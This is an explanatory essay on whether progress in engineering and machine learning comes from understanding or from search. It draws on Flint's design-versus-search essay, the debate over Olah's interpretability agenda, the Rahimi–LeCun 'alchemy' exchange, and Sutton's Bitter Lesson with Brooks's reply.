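# Understanding or search: what drives progress in engineering and machine learning

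## What search, design and understanding mean here

Engineers have two broad ways of making a thing better, and most engineering mixes them. They can work out how materials and parts behave and use that knowledge to put them together, as a bridge builder does with steel and load tables. Or they can try many variants, measure each one and keep whatever does well, as plant breeders did for centuries before anyone knew about genes.

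People who work on AI disagree about where progress comes from, because modern AI systems often work well without anyone being able to say how. Such a system is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A computer finds the weights by repeatedly correcting them against examples, so nobody picks them by hand. Some people hold that lasting progress needs understanding. Others think progress comes from trial and measurement, with explanations following later. A middle position is that understanding is useful because it helps engineers decide what to try next. The answer affects how much money should go to studying how trained networks work internally. The argument is confusing, mostly because "search" and "understanding" each cover several things.

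### Design and search

Alex Flint contrasts search with design in *Search versus design*, a 2020 essay on how people build things and come to trust them. For Flint, design means learning what the available materials can do and building up from them step by step. Search means writing down an objective function (a rule that scores every candidate), setting up a process that evaluates many candidates, and taking the one that scores highest.

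In Flint's account, design alternates between construction and factorization. Construction means using existing materials to make something that works. Factorization means splitting the result into parts, each with a short description that people can rely on without looking inside. Flint calls this description a story, and a helpful story is both simple and accurate. A simple story is convenient for a human mind, which is different from being mathematically short. For example, most people find a set of linked database tables easier to grasp than a ring in abstract algebra. A story is accurate if someone can treat the part as though it were as simple as the story without being harmed or surprised. An artefact together with its helpful story is an "abstraction layer".

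Flint's example is a garden shed. The builder knows that two-by-fours are strong enough to hold up a shed, can be cut to any length or at any angle, and do not bend. The builder doesn't need to know how the sawmill cut them or how the shop priced them. This story about two-by-fours is tiny, true and enough to build with. Similarly, a programmer who uses the Postgres database can add a "row" to a "table" and later get the same row back without knowing which bits sit where in the computer's memory. Flint calls an artefact comprehensible when this pattern repeats all the way down, with every part made of parts that have helpful stories of their own and only a limited amount of glue between them. A car is comprehensible in this sense, but a tree is not, even after centuries of botany.

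Programmers need both construction and factorizing. If they only construct, they end up with a tangle, forget what the pieces do and fall back on dull trial and error. Construction also supplies the evidence for factorizing, so programmers who factorize too early write elaborate stories about a problem they have not yet met. Flint, who kept notes while writing a small script, recorded an example in which an online service kept returning the error "403 Forbidden". He took this for a login problem because that is what the code normally means. He then tried the names of existing and nonexistent projects and found that the service gave the same error for any project not yet created. This trial and error was part of design because it corrected his story about the service as well as his code.

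Search is construction without factorization. The process repeatedly makes a candidate, scores it and adjusts it, and nothing in this loop requires any part to have a story. Flint also offers a reason to expect that the parts won't have one. Nearly all valid Python programs are spaghetti code, so a process that rewards performance alone will by default produce it. This argument seems too quick, because a search doesn't return the average program, and whether high-scoring programs tend to be orderly is an empirical question. Flint also makes a weaker, safer claim about a network that tells cats from dogs. The network has a good story on the outside (a picture goes in, a label with a probability comes out), and a programmer can build with it on that basis, but nobody shaped its inner parts to have stories too.

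### Random search and directed search

It is easy to hear "search" as "random guessing", and most search in machine learning is nothing of the kind.

In random search each candidate comes from a fixed distribution, and earlier results have no influence on the next draw. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, a survey of methods for choosing the settings of learning programs, call such methods "memoryless". The arithmetic is simple. If a single draw succeeds with probability p, then K independent draws produce at least one success with probability

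1 − (1 − p)^K.

Suppose m settings matter and a candidate succeeds only if each of them falls in the right half of its range, so that a random draw succeeds with probability p = 1/2^m. With three such settings, 23 draws give a 95% chance of at least one success. Reaching the same chance takes about 3,000 draws with ten settings and about three million with twenty. Settings that make no difference don't increase the number of draws needed, which is why random search works fairly well when only a few settings matter.

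*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) gives a baseline for finding a whole network by random guessing. A function that answers yes or no at random will fit n training examples with probability 1/2^n, or about one in 10^30 for a hundred examples. Networks with random weights are not random functions, so their odds differ, but nobody trains a large network from scratch by guessing weights at random.

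Directed search uses something already known to choose the next candidate. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, explains it with noughts and crosses in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* (2021). A programmer who plays the game badly could use brute force, listing every possible strategy and playing them all against each other. Or the programmer could start from one strategy, change a handful of its moves at random, keep the change if the new version wins more games, and repeat. This local search still involves guessing, but each guess starts from the best strategy found so far.

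Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, takes the guess out of the step. For every weight, the computer calculates how the error on some examples would change if that weight went up slightly while the others stayed put. The full list of these numbers is the gradient. Then it moves all the weights at once:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the calculated effect of that weight on it, and η is the size of the step. Cotra compares this to trying every possible direction at once instead of sampling a few. With billions of weights, sampling a few would be hopeless.

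Gradient descent does involve chance, because the starting weights are random and so, usually, is the choice of examples for each step (hence "stochastic" gradient descent). But the steps are calculated. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) contrasts gradient descent with "Guess and Check", which draws entire settings of the weights from a fixed distribution. Only Guess and Check is random search. Gradient descent is still search in Flint's sense, though, because the gradient gives a direction for changing each weight but doesn't show what the weight is for.

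How well random guessing works depends on how common good solutions are in the region where one guesses. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio wrote in 2001 that random guessing "cannot be viewed as a reasonable learning algorithm". In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of language models that had already been through pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. The noise almost never helped small models, but it helped more often as the models got larger, across a family that ran from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Their method draws many noisy copies, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote among their answers. On models of up to 8 billion weights, it mostly matched or beat the standard methods for the same amount of training computation. But voting takes 50 times as much computation per answer, and part of the gain came from better formatting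 rather than better reasoning.

The guesses are independent of one another, but randomness alone doesn't explain their success, because gradient descent had already found the neighbourhood they came from. Similarly, an engineer might pick sensible ranges from experience and then run a random search over settings within them. A search can owe most of its success to whatever determined where to look, which makes credit hard to assign.

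### Two levels of search in machine learning

Training searches over the weights of one network. Researchers conduct a higher-level search over architectures (the layout of the network), training data, and hyperparameters (settings such as the step size η).

Franceschi and colleagues point to the "nested nature" of the upper search. Write λ for a choice of settings, A(λ) for the training run that uses them, and M for a measure of how well the resulting model does. The researcher wants the λ with the best score

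f(λ) = M(A(λ)),

and to learn a single value of f somebody has to carry out a complete training run. Their example, a mid-sized image network on a small standard set of pictures, takes more than two hours on a rented machine. So the upper search gets few tries. It usually gets no gradient either, because nobody has a workable formula that links the settings to the score.

Researchers can still direct the search. Bayesian optimization fits an approximate model of f, one that is quick to evaluate, to the trials so far and uses it to pick the next trial, balancing regions with few trials against regions that look promising. DeepMind used this method to tune AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Franceschi and colleagues say that its success depended critically on the tuning. They also describe a 2015 experiment by Yogatama and colleagues on classifying product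 reviews as positive or negative. Logistic regression, a very simple method, scored 91.56% once its settings had been tuned properly, while two convolutional networks, then the state of the art, scored 91.58% and 92.22%. A researcher who compared the networks with an untuned logistic regression could easily have mistaken the effect of tuning for an advantage of the architecture.

For language models, the upper search looks more like laboratory work. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models, trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. It advises that "reasoning alone isn't enough". For instance, adding scientific papers to the training data can make small models worse, even though papers look like ideal training text. The playbook's explanation is that papers are too specialised and too narrow in style, but this explanation came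 after the result. The team's rule was to change nothing without a test showing that the change helped. They started from a proven design and tried promising changes in ablations, short runs that alter one part to measure what it contributes. They kept what worked and tested the next change on top of it.

That is directed search, and it takes a good deal of judgement. Hugging Face warns against testing every combination, since no team has the time or computing power, and says that knowing which experiments are worth running matters as much as knowing how to run them. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the playbook, ablations and debugging took over 160,000 GPU-hours (hours of work on one AI chip), more than half as many as the final training run.

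Someone who claims that "search produced this model" therefore needs to say which level they mean. Hardly anyone disputes that the computer searched at the lower level. The disagreement is over whether the people working at the upper level succeed because they know something or because they run a lot of tests.

### Understanding a model and understanding a method

"Understanding" also has two meanings. It can mean understanding the weights and activity of a particular trained model, called model understanding here, or understanding why a choice of architecture, learning algorithm and settings works well for some task, called method understanding. Steven Byrnes drew this distinction in a comment on evhub's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post about the ideas of Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of networks.

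Olah's reply to Byrnes contains an example of model understanding, a fact about what one network computes and where. In InceptionV1, a network that recognises images, a cluster of neurons detects three-dimensional curvature, and the whole cluster forms in one specific place.

A small experiment by Gan and Isola is an example of method understanding. They gave small networks different pretraining on continuing simple curves, then added random noise to the weights and looked at how the networks continued a straight line. With no pretraining, the noise had almost no effect. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, such as sine waves, lines and sawtooths, the noisy copies produced many different continuations, some of them close to the right one. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, and noise didn't improve it. So variety in the pretraining data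 seems to be what makes a network easy to adapt by small random changes. This explains something about a method without examining individual neurons.

Researchers can have method understanding without model understanding, or the reverse. Byrnes expected them to pursue method understanding even without deliberate support, because it helps them build better systems. He thought model understanding mattered more for safety and would need that support. Olah replied that many people expect model understanding to lead to method understanding.

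Interpretability research examines the inside of trained networks to explain what they compute. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah describes the goal as turning a network's weights into something like source code, the readable text of a program. The network never had source code because training produced the weights directly. Interpretability's immediate result is model understanding. Olah also hopes for "deliberate design", which means improving models by knowing why they work, but that requires a second step.

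### Three questions in one

"Does progress come from understanding or from search?" combines three separate questions: what has produced progress so far, what makes a product trustworthy, and what will produce progress next.

Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. Flint grants that search solves problems nobody can solve by design, such as recognizing cats and dogs in pictures, but still holds that a complicated product deserves trust only when people understand how it works. Conversely, a chemist may derive a drug from a detailed theory of a disease, and doctors will still want to see trial results before they trust it.

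The record is also an unreliable guide to the future, because the balance between thinking and testing depends on conditions that change. The 2001 conclusion about random guessing still holds for untrained networks, but it fails for guesses near the weights of large pretrained ones, because pretraining changed what lies nearby. The time and hardware needed for a trial can also rise or fall, and the habits that work when a trial takes a second differ from those that work when it takes three months and a building full of chips.

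## The case that progress rests on understanding

Some people hold that engineering depends on understanding, and that AI only looks like an exception. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put this view briefly in a comment on evhub's post about Chris Olah. He wrote that anyone who wants something useful that behaves as intended has to "understand how things work and put them together in a deliberate way". Combining parts at random, he argued, produces something that either fails or has unwanted side effects. Shah thought this was true in basically every field of science and engineering.

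Because Shah's claim covers side effects, a product of search can score well and still support it. He would expect to see networks that pass their benchmarks and then cause problems in use.

"Basically every field" seems too strong. Plant breeders did well without genetics, and the smallpox vaccine came before anyone had a clear idea of what a virus was. Shah could reply that vaccination was still deliberate, because its inventor knew that cowpox protects people from smallpox and used that fact. Flint's shed builder likewise knows that two-by-fours are strong without knowing why. But if this kind of knowledge counts as understanding, then some understanding comes from trying things and noticing what happens, and the position becomes much easier to defend and less interesting.

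Evolution is a harder case for this argument because, as evhub pointed out in the same discussion, it produced general intelligence through "dumb black box search". Blind search can work with enough time and enough organisms, but few engineers can search on that scale. Shah contrasts deliberate combination with random combination, but gradient descent is neither, so his argument against random assembly doesn't directly apply to it. The argument applies better to researchers' own search over architectures, data and settings.

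### The unseen failures

Shah argued that throwing things together doesn't work well in AI. He expected people to object that it works surprisingly well, and answered that outsiders don't see all the attempts that fail.

This is an argument from selective reporting, and a little arithmetic shows how strong the effect could be. Let s be the true share of attempts that succeed, a the share of successes that people report, and b the share of failures that they report. Then the share of successes among the reported attempts is

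sa / (sa + (1 − s)b).

Suppose that only 2% of blind attempts succeed, and that researchers report every success and one failure in a hundred. A reader of the literature will then see a success rate of 67%. If deliberate attempts succeed 20% of the time and researchers report them in the same way, the reader will see 96%. One method is ten times as reliable as the other, and in print they both look fine. (These numbers are invented.)

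Researchers probably do report selectively. As evhub describes the field in 2019, researchers earned academic credit mainly through conference papers, which reviewers judged mostly by whether they set a new benchmark record. Hiring and promotion depended on such papers. A researcher who tried forty changes and found one that helped had a strong incentive to write about only that one.

The amount of work outsiders don't normally see can also be large, as it was for SmolLM3. But Hugging Face's total for ablations and debugging doesn't separate failures from successes, or blind attempts from reasoned ones, so it shows only that Shah could be right.

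Even if Shah is right about the failures, hidden failures alone don't establish his conclusion, which requires a difference in the true success rates. Deliberate attempts have hidden failures too. Many elegant ideas about why networks learn must have led to changes that made no difference, and nobody published those either.

The other gap is that success rates don't account for the resources each method uses. Search is expected to fail most of the time, which is fine when each failure uses few resources. Take the invented success rates again, 2% for blind trials and 20% for deliberate ones, and suppose that a trial uses 1 unit of resources and working out a good reason for it uses another 19. A success then takes an average of 1/0.02 = 50 units by blind trial and 20/0.2 = 100 by deliberate trial, so blind trial is more efficient despite failing 98% of the time. If a trial uses 10 units instead,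 the averages become 500 and 145, and working out a reason first is much more efficient.

Shah offered no data, but a lab could probably gather useful evidence by logging all its training runs for a year or so, including those it abandoned. Before each run, the researcher would write down what the change should do and why, because people can easily explain a result once they have it. The reason might be a mechanism ("this should stop the gradients from vanishing"), a resemblance to something that worked before, or just curiosity. The lab would then compare the gain per unit of cost for each kind of reason, counting the researchers' time as well as the chips.

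A log like this would still have a flaw, since researchers may save their careful reasoning for hard problems and fiddle with the easy ones. To address this, the lab could draw up one list of possible changes and split its budget in half. Half would go to testing changes that researchers chose from the list by argument, and the rest to testing changes that a program picked from it at random. The lab would also have to follow the successful changes to see which ones failed at larger scale or brought the side effects that Shah predicts. If he is right, the random half should produce very few lasting improvements.

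### Deliberate design

Olah's version of the position is more about machine learning's future than its past. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the 2019 post as evhub, presents it as his own interpretation of Olah's views, though Olah commented that it was pretty accurate. In this account, researchers now try many techniques on benchmarks and keep what works. With much better tools for looking inside networks, they could learn why a model works, use that knowledge to improve it, and better predict where it will fail.

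A large part of the field would record what existing models do without building anything new, much as some biologists study individual proteins and their interactions. One early finding of this kind is that image networks often recognise a dog facing either way by detecting left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combining the two detectors. Olah hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists for this work because they already know how to study complicated things that nobody designed.

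He also expected researchers' worries to change, and used bridges to explain why. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not realise that a bigger one could be dangerous. Once they have seen a proper structural analysis of a bridge, they will notice when a bridge doesn't have one. Similarly, in 2019 it was completely normal for researchers to know nothing about how their models worked inside. If they came to understand their models even partly, what they still didn't know might start to alarm them.

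In the comments, Raemon worried that some understanding could be more dangerous than none, because it might be enough to build a powerful system but not enough to make it safe. In the bridge analogy, builders might learn enough to put up a much longer bridge before they learn what wind does to it. Shah thought this less likely than the simple story, in which people who understand a system better are more likely to get what they want from it. He gives less weight to an effect the more steps of reasoning it takes to reach it. He also objected that, by Raemon's reasoning, people would reach the capable but unsafe stage first whatever they did, and never get past it. Neither side had evidence about whether a dangerous middle stage exists, and discounting long chains of reasoning, though sensible, can't settle the question.

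Olah said that principled design would need a lot of progress to compete seriously with existing machine learning practice and neural architecture search (automated search over network layouts), which he called "formidable competitors". His best candidate for a success so far was work on the checkerboard patterns that some networks leave in images. He noted that this work did more to get models to do what people intended than to raise benchmark scores.

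Researchers may also be unable to get this understanding. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, considered this the strongest argument against the whole direction. By then Olah's team had published real findings about the insides of networks, but they had inspected neurons and weights by hand, and Filan didn't expect that to scale. A bridge engineer's theory of loads works for the next bridge too, and Olah's analogy depends on there being a similarly general theory for networks.

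### Tests and the cases they miss

Flint's argument is about trust, and in particular about how anyone could know that a thing found by search will go on working.

Suppose a programmer who has never heard of sorting algorithms needs a program that puts whole numbers in order, and a single wrong answer will kill people. The programmer can either train a network or write a program from scratch. Conditions for training are nearly ideal, because the programmer knows exactly what a sorted list is, can generate unlimited examples and knows what kinds of input to expect. The network passes every test, but Flint still wouldn't want to deploy it, because infinitely many lists remain untried, including every list that is longer than those tested or contains a larger number.

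If the network gets a fraction p of lists wrong, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is three in a million, it has about a 5% chance of passing a million tests. Passing a million tests is therefore good evidence that the network fails on fewer than about three lists in a million, provided that the lists in use come from the same source as the tests. The tests give no such bound for a list twice as long as any they included.

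Insertion sort, by contrast, takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. If the first k numbers are in order, the first k + 1 will be in order after the next insertion. This argument covers lists of every length, including those nobody will ever test. To get anything like this argument for the network, Flint would go through the layers, track what happens to each number, and write ordinary code for larger and larger pieces until he could judge whether the whole network sorts.

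Flint thinks testing alone may be enough for simple products, but he points out that the American regulator also wants aircraft manufacturers to describe each subsystem and how it works.

One commenter replied that a formal proof would do just as well. If a computer has checked a proof that some code sorts correctly, people can rely on the code without understanding it. That seems right, but only where someone can state exactly what success means. The commenter's own example of a task without such a definition was turning pictures of horses into pictures of zebras, which neural networks can do. The example also suggests a limit to design. Clever programmers with no pictures to work from would probably fail at the task however good their instructions were, because it requires a lot of detail about horses and zebras, perhaps more than one person can hold in mind, and there may be no central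 insight to find.

Another commenter said he would pick the network over a human sorter, as long as it had passed several million tests and the inputs in use resembled the tested ones. He would prefer not to build a system in which one wrong output is a catastrophe. Flint answered that humans are terrible at sorting numbers, so beating them is a low standard, and that making a system safe against the failure of any one component is extremely hard. The commenter thought the low standard was the right one, since nuclear plants and factories routinely rely on fallible people. He argued that everyone would want to redesign a system that needed a human to sort perfectly.

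Flint conceded that the example was unrealistic and made a narrower claim. He argued that some conditions must hold at every step, such as that no action of an AI system ever pushes the Earth's temperature outside the range people can survive. Somebody has to look inside the system, he said, to be sure that such a condition holds. The commenter agreed that a guarantee would be nice, but said he would be very happy with a human assistant who shared his aims, even though hunger or some other extreme situation might change the assistant's aims.

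People trust human assistants without inspecting their brains, so trust can't always require knowing how a thing works. But people have a lifetime of experience with other people, and know roughly how hunger affects them. They have much less experience with any given network, and the next model may behave differently. The commenter also granted that mistakes by AI systems will matter more as people let those systems make more decisions. The human comparison therefore weakens Flint's general rule, but there is still a good case for inspecting systems when people have little experience with them and the stakes are high.

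### Whether the story does any work

Several readers objected to Flint's contrast between orderly design and messy search, pointing out that search produces order too. Evolution produced animals, which have bones for structure, muscles that pull and a tube for food. Flint agreed about the parts but said people also need an accurate account of what each one does. Another reader made a similar point about medicine, where the organs make sense but the level below them mostly doesn't.

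A reader argued that designed machines can be opaque too, and imagined sending a pile of smartphones to Isaac Newton. Engineers designed every piece, but Newton would have worked out almost nothing about them. A modern engineer copes because the phone has written specifications and resembles earlier phones. Flint replied that people understand the artefact together with its documentation. He argued that Newton could have learned how a smartphone works given the same reading, since some people alive today have done so by the age of 30. He accepted the point about resemblance, which is awkward for his case because it means that a radically new design could be nearly as opaque as a trained network, at least at first. It's also doubtful that any one person understands a whole smartphone, rather than knowing their own part and trusting other people's accounts of the rest.

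Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked whether a thing works because of the explanation people give for it or because somebody evaluated it and kept it. He expected both to play a part in most practical things, since people design something, test it and repeat the process a few times. Many things also work because they resemble others that worked. He suspected that designers search through possibilities in their heads without noticing. Flint had found little that felt like search in his notes on writing a script, but he admitted that he couldn't observe much of his own thinking.

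Flint's main answer was that he hadn't meant the story to be a cause. An air conditioner doesn't run because of its manual, which the manufacturer may have written afterwards, but the manual helps as long as it truthfully describes how the machine works. This defends his view about trust well, but it concedes much of the case that progress rests on understanding. If a true account written afterwards is good enough, then search could produce the machine and understanding could follow. Flint wanted the two together because it is far easier to explain something that somebody built to be explained. He thought that searching for a machine and a manual at the same time wouldn't help, because the search would have no way to check whether the manual was true.

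Flint had a better answer about trial and error. When a test fails, as with the "403 Forbidden" error, he usually corrects his understanding of the problem as well as his code, and the new understanding helps with cases he hasn't met yet, whereas a gradient step changes only the weights. But he agreed with Christiano that the development of a company's product over several years, or of semiconductor manufacturing, does look like local search.

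## The case that progress rests on search

People who favour search would say that most engineering looks like the local search that Flint saw in chip-making. Someone finds something that works, others vary it and keep the improvements, and an explanation comes later, if at all. They may add that waiting for the explanation does harm, because it leads people to choose methods they can explain over methods that work better.

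### The alchemy exchange

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, and Benjamin Recht won the "test of time" award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper they had presented there a decade earlier. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he granted that alchemists had discovered metallurgy, glass-making and medicines. But they also thought they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists later had to dismantle 2,000 years of their theories. Rahimi wanted systems that affect healthcare and elections to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge". He got a 40-second ovation, according to Awesome Capital's *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy* (2018).

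One concern Rahimi and Recht raised in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) was that practitioners adjust a network's layout until the usual kinds of gradient descent can train it. A training algorithm that reduces the error on the training examples faster can then do worse on new examples, because people have selected the network to suit the old algorithm. They also corrected one of the speech's horror stories, which had turned out to be an ordinary software bug in which rounding changed a setting from 0.999 to 1 and made the program divide by zero.

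Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People had the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics and the computer before computer science. He explained that theorists like simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. If so, an invention helps bring about the theory by giving theorists a reason to work on it.

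LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. Nobody could prove that training a neural network would lead to a good solution, although in practice it often did. Researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years and worked on methods that came with proofs. LeCun compared these researchers to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light while knowing they are somewhere else.

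Rahimi replied six hours later, much more mildly, in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He agreed that alchemical approaches are important and speed the field up. He said his complaint was mainly about teaching, because people like LeCun had built good intuitions by running many experiments, while newcomers see only whole models that somehow work. He wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would pass those intuitions on. LeCun replied that simple theorems about neural networks might not exist, just as no general formula gives the paths of three bodies under gravity. He may be right, but astronomers know a lot about orbits without such a formula.

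Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. Rahimi and Recht said they weren't asking anyone to slow down, and that by rigour they mostly meant controlled experiments, as in physics, rather than more mathematics. According to the news story *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues recommended ablations of new algorithms in 2018, much like those Hugging Face later ran on SmolLM3. A reader of Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* complained that LeCun was attacking an imaginary theorist who forbids the use of anything nobody fully understands. The post itself argued that someone who wants to map the ground, rather than find the keys, can sensibly start under the street light, where they can see.

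LeCun's list of inventions is considerably weaker evidence that search comes first than it looks, because the order of dates doesn't show how much the inventors knew before the mature theory existed. He included radio, which came before information theory, but Maxwell had predicted radio waves from his theory of electromagnetism about twenty years before Hertz produced them. Turing described a general-purpose computer on paper in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. Watt had no theory of thermodynamics, but he measured how much steam an existing engine wasted before he improved it.

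The neglect of neural networks is better evidence because it concerns a choice between methods. LeCun worked on neural networks himself, so he wasn't neutral. But if he's right that there was already ample evidence for them, then people who demanded a proof first chose badly, regardless of what the examples of Watt and Maxwell show.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program through rewards), argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have far outperformed methods that rely on people's knowledge of the task.

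His first case is chess, where most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game. The machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 instead relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Go followed the same course twenty years later, though its programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

In speech recognition, some entrants to a 1970s competition built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. They lost to systems that used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and use statistics to find the most likely one. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to find edges or simple solid shapes. Modern networks perform much better with almost none of this built in.

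Sutton uses "search" in a slightly different sense from the one that matters here. The chess machine searched through moves while it played, but engineers wrote the program and could explain how it worked. Chess therefore shows that computation can replace knowledge of chess, but not that search can replace design. The cases where a computer learned its own weights are better evidence for the search position.

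The mechanism behind the pattern is the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as though the amount available were fixed, and then knowledge of the task is one of the few ways to do better. But within slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available. Suppose its price halves every two years and that some hand-built knowledge is worth as much as ten times more computation. A rival without the knowledge can then match the original result for the same money after

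2 × log₂(10) ≈ 6.6 years.

That isn't enough to prove Sutton's point, because the team with the knowledge can buy the cheaper computation too. If the knowledge were always worth a factor of ten, that team would stay ahead forever. So the argument works only if hand-built methods stop improving, and Sutton says they do. Built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it worse at using extra computation. Researchers also become attached to their approach, and working on it leaves them less time for the alternative. Finally, he thinks the things people try to build in, such as how to think about space or objects, are endlessly complicated, so nobody can finish building them in.

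Sutton chose his four cases himself, so they aren't a fair sample. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* mentions two later checks. One reviewed twenty years of papers from a computer vision conference and concluded that the field had followed Sutton's principles closely. This may reflect what researchers came to prefer more than what worked. The other, *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, compared ways of improving one family of reinforcement learning programs. General methods for keeping gradient-based training stable did much better than improvements specific to reinforcement learning. This supports Sutton on generality, but the general methods came from an idea about what goes wrong in training, which is method understanding.

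Sutton's argument in the essay is narrower than people often assume. He writes that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", even though in practice they tend to. He also wants researchers to build in "meta-methods", general procedures that can discover the complicated details themselves. Someone has to invent those procedures, and Sutton gives no reason to think that understanding how learning works would be useless for that. He doesn't discuss whether people should study a network after training it. But he does call the contents of minds "irredeemably complex", and if that is also true of trained networks, Olah's hope of reading them like source code looks much less realistic.

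It isn't clear whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit the bitter lesson. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton about this in a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that these models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, since they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to replace them, which he would count as another instance of the lesson. Patel asked why such learning couldn't start from a language model. Sutton answered that it could in principle, but that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice.

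The bitter lesson risks being unfalsifiable, because people can credit computation if language models keep succeeding and blame the human knowledge in those models if something else replaces them. Sutton's own prediction can be tested, however. It would be wrong if the best systems in, say, fifteen years still began by learning from human text.

### Knowledge in the search space and the score

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argues that people had only moved the human ingenuity in AI somewhere else, not removed it.

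Brooks's main example is convolution, which lets an image network use the same small detector at every position in a picture, so that it can recognise an object anywhere in the frame. People designed this structure because they knew that a dog is still a dog wherever it appears. A detector that looks at a patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 9 weights. Using a separate detector for each position in a picture of 200 by 200 pixels would take about 360,000 weights, and each detector would have to learn from only the objects that appeared at its position. Brooks says that making networks learn this structure for themselves would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

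People also designed attention, the central operation in today's language models. For each word, the network calculates how much weight to give the words around it. Training sets only the numbers in this calculation.

Brooks argues that human knowledge also contributes to the score, because people collect and label the training pictures, and the labels encode what they want the network to learn. He calls it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a similar point about language models, since human choices affect their pretraining data, fine-tuning and reward design. He also doubts that the self-taught Go program AlphaZero is much of a counterexample, because Go is a closed game with fixed rules.

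These points refute the claim that search succeeds without knowledge. They weaken Sutton's argument much less, because he lists convolution among the few ideas that modern vision networks kept. He and Brooks disagree mostly about which knowledge to build in and how much. One of Brooks's readers suggested encoding knowledge so that it rules out wrong solutions but not right ones. Convolution more or less does this, so it can keep reducing the computation needed as networks grow.

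Rules about particular objects are less likely to pass that test. The programmer geohot, who set out to make a machine that drives like a human, argues in *Where the Bitter Lesson Ends* (2024) that driving software shouldn't mention traffic cones, because human DNA doesn't mention them and people learn about them by seeing them.

Defenders of search also argue that people have thought of many clever structures for networks, and that convolution is one of those that survived testing. The fact that somebody designed it, they say, doesn't show whether the design or the testing deserves more credit.

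Brooks also objected to the cost, arguing in 2019 that the approach was unsustainable because chips were improving more slowly and only very large companies could pay for so much computation. This has been a poor forecast. Companies kept paying, and by the time of Patel's interview language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Evolution as an existence proof

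The simplest argument for the search position is evhub's point that evolution produced general intelligence blindly. Mutation and recombination produce variants, and some leave more offspring than others, without anyone understanding why. In most other examples of search, an engineer chose the candidates or the score, but evolution had no engineer. So understanding can't be strictly necessary for producing intelligence.

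The usual reply is that evolution searched on a far larger scale than engineers can. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that the brains of higher animals, which have a great deal of structure at birth, took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. This also weakens the traffic cone argument, since a child who learns about cones starts with that structure. As a crude illustration, a million animals with one generation a year for 500 million years would make 5 × 10¹⁴ lives. If each life were a two-hour training run, about as long as for the mid-sized image network that Franceschi and colleagues describe, a million machines would need more than 100,000 years to complete them all.

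The reply doesn't refute the existence proof, which only has to show that something can happen, but it counts heavily against the idea that a lab could succeed the same way. The proof also doesn't show how often such a search succeeds, because there are no observers in the places where evolution failed to produce intelligence.

However, a lab doesn't have to be as wasteful as evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope notes that the animals of one generation together go through many billions of learning steps and then die. Most of what they learned is lost, whereas gradient descent keeps its progress from one step to the next. Karpathy, in a text that MarketNews reposted, calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid starting from scratch. But pretraining uses a huge number of documents written by people, many of whom understood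 what they were writing about, so it is a poor example of search without understanding.

### A dozen tweaks

Olah, who has every reason to favor understanding, made one of the few direct comparisons between understanding and search. In his reply to Byrnes under evhub's post, he explained why looking inside a model ought to help. An ordinary experiment gives a researcher one or two bits of information, because it shows little more than whether the error went up or down. A researcher who understood the resulting model could learn far more from the same experiment. For instance, his team knew where InceptionV1 detects three-dimensional curvature, which suggested that adding neurons there might help the network detect it better.

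By his account, his team spent "a bunch of time" thinking about the model and concluded that extra neurons there might help on that one dimension. Meanwhile, somebody else added layers at random, tried a dozen other architecture changes and got much better results.

This is an anecdote, and Olah didn't say whether his team ever tested its idea. Their goals also differed, since his team was thinking about a particular ability and the other researcher presumably wanted a better overall score. Still, the comparison suggests that a researcher who wanted a better image network in 2019 would have done well to try things rather than reason carefully about neurons.

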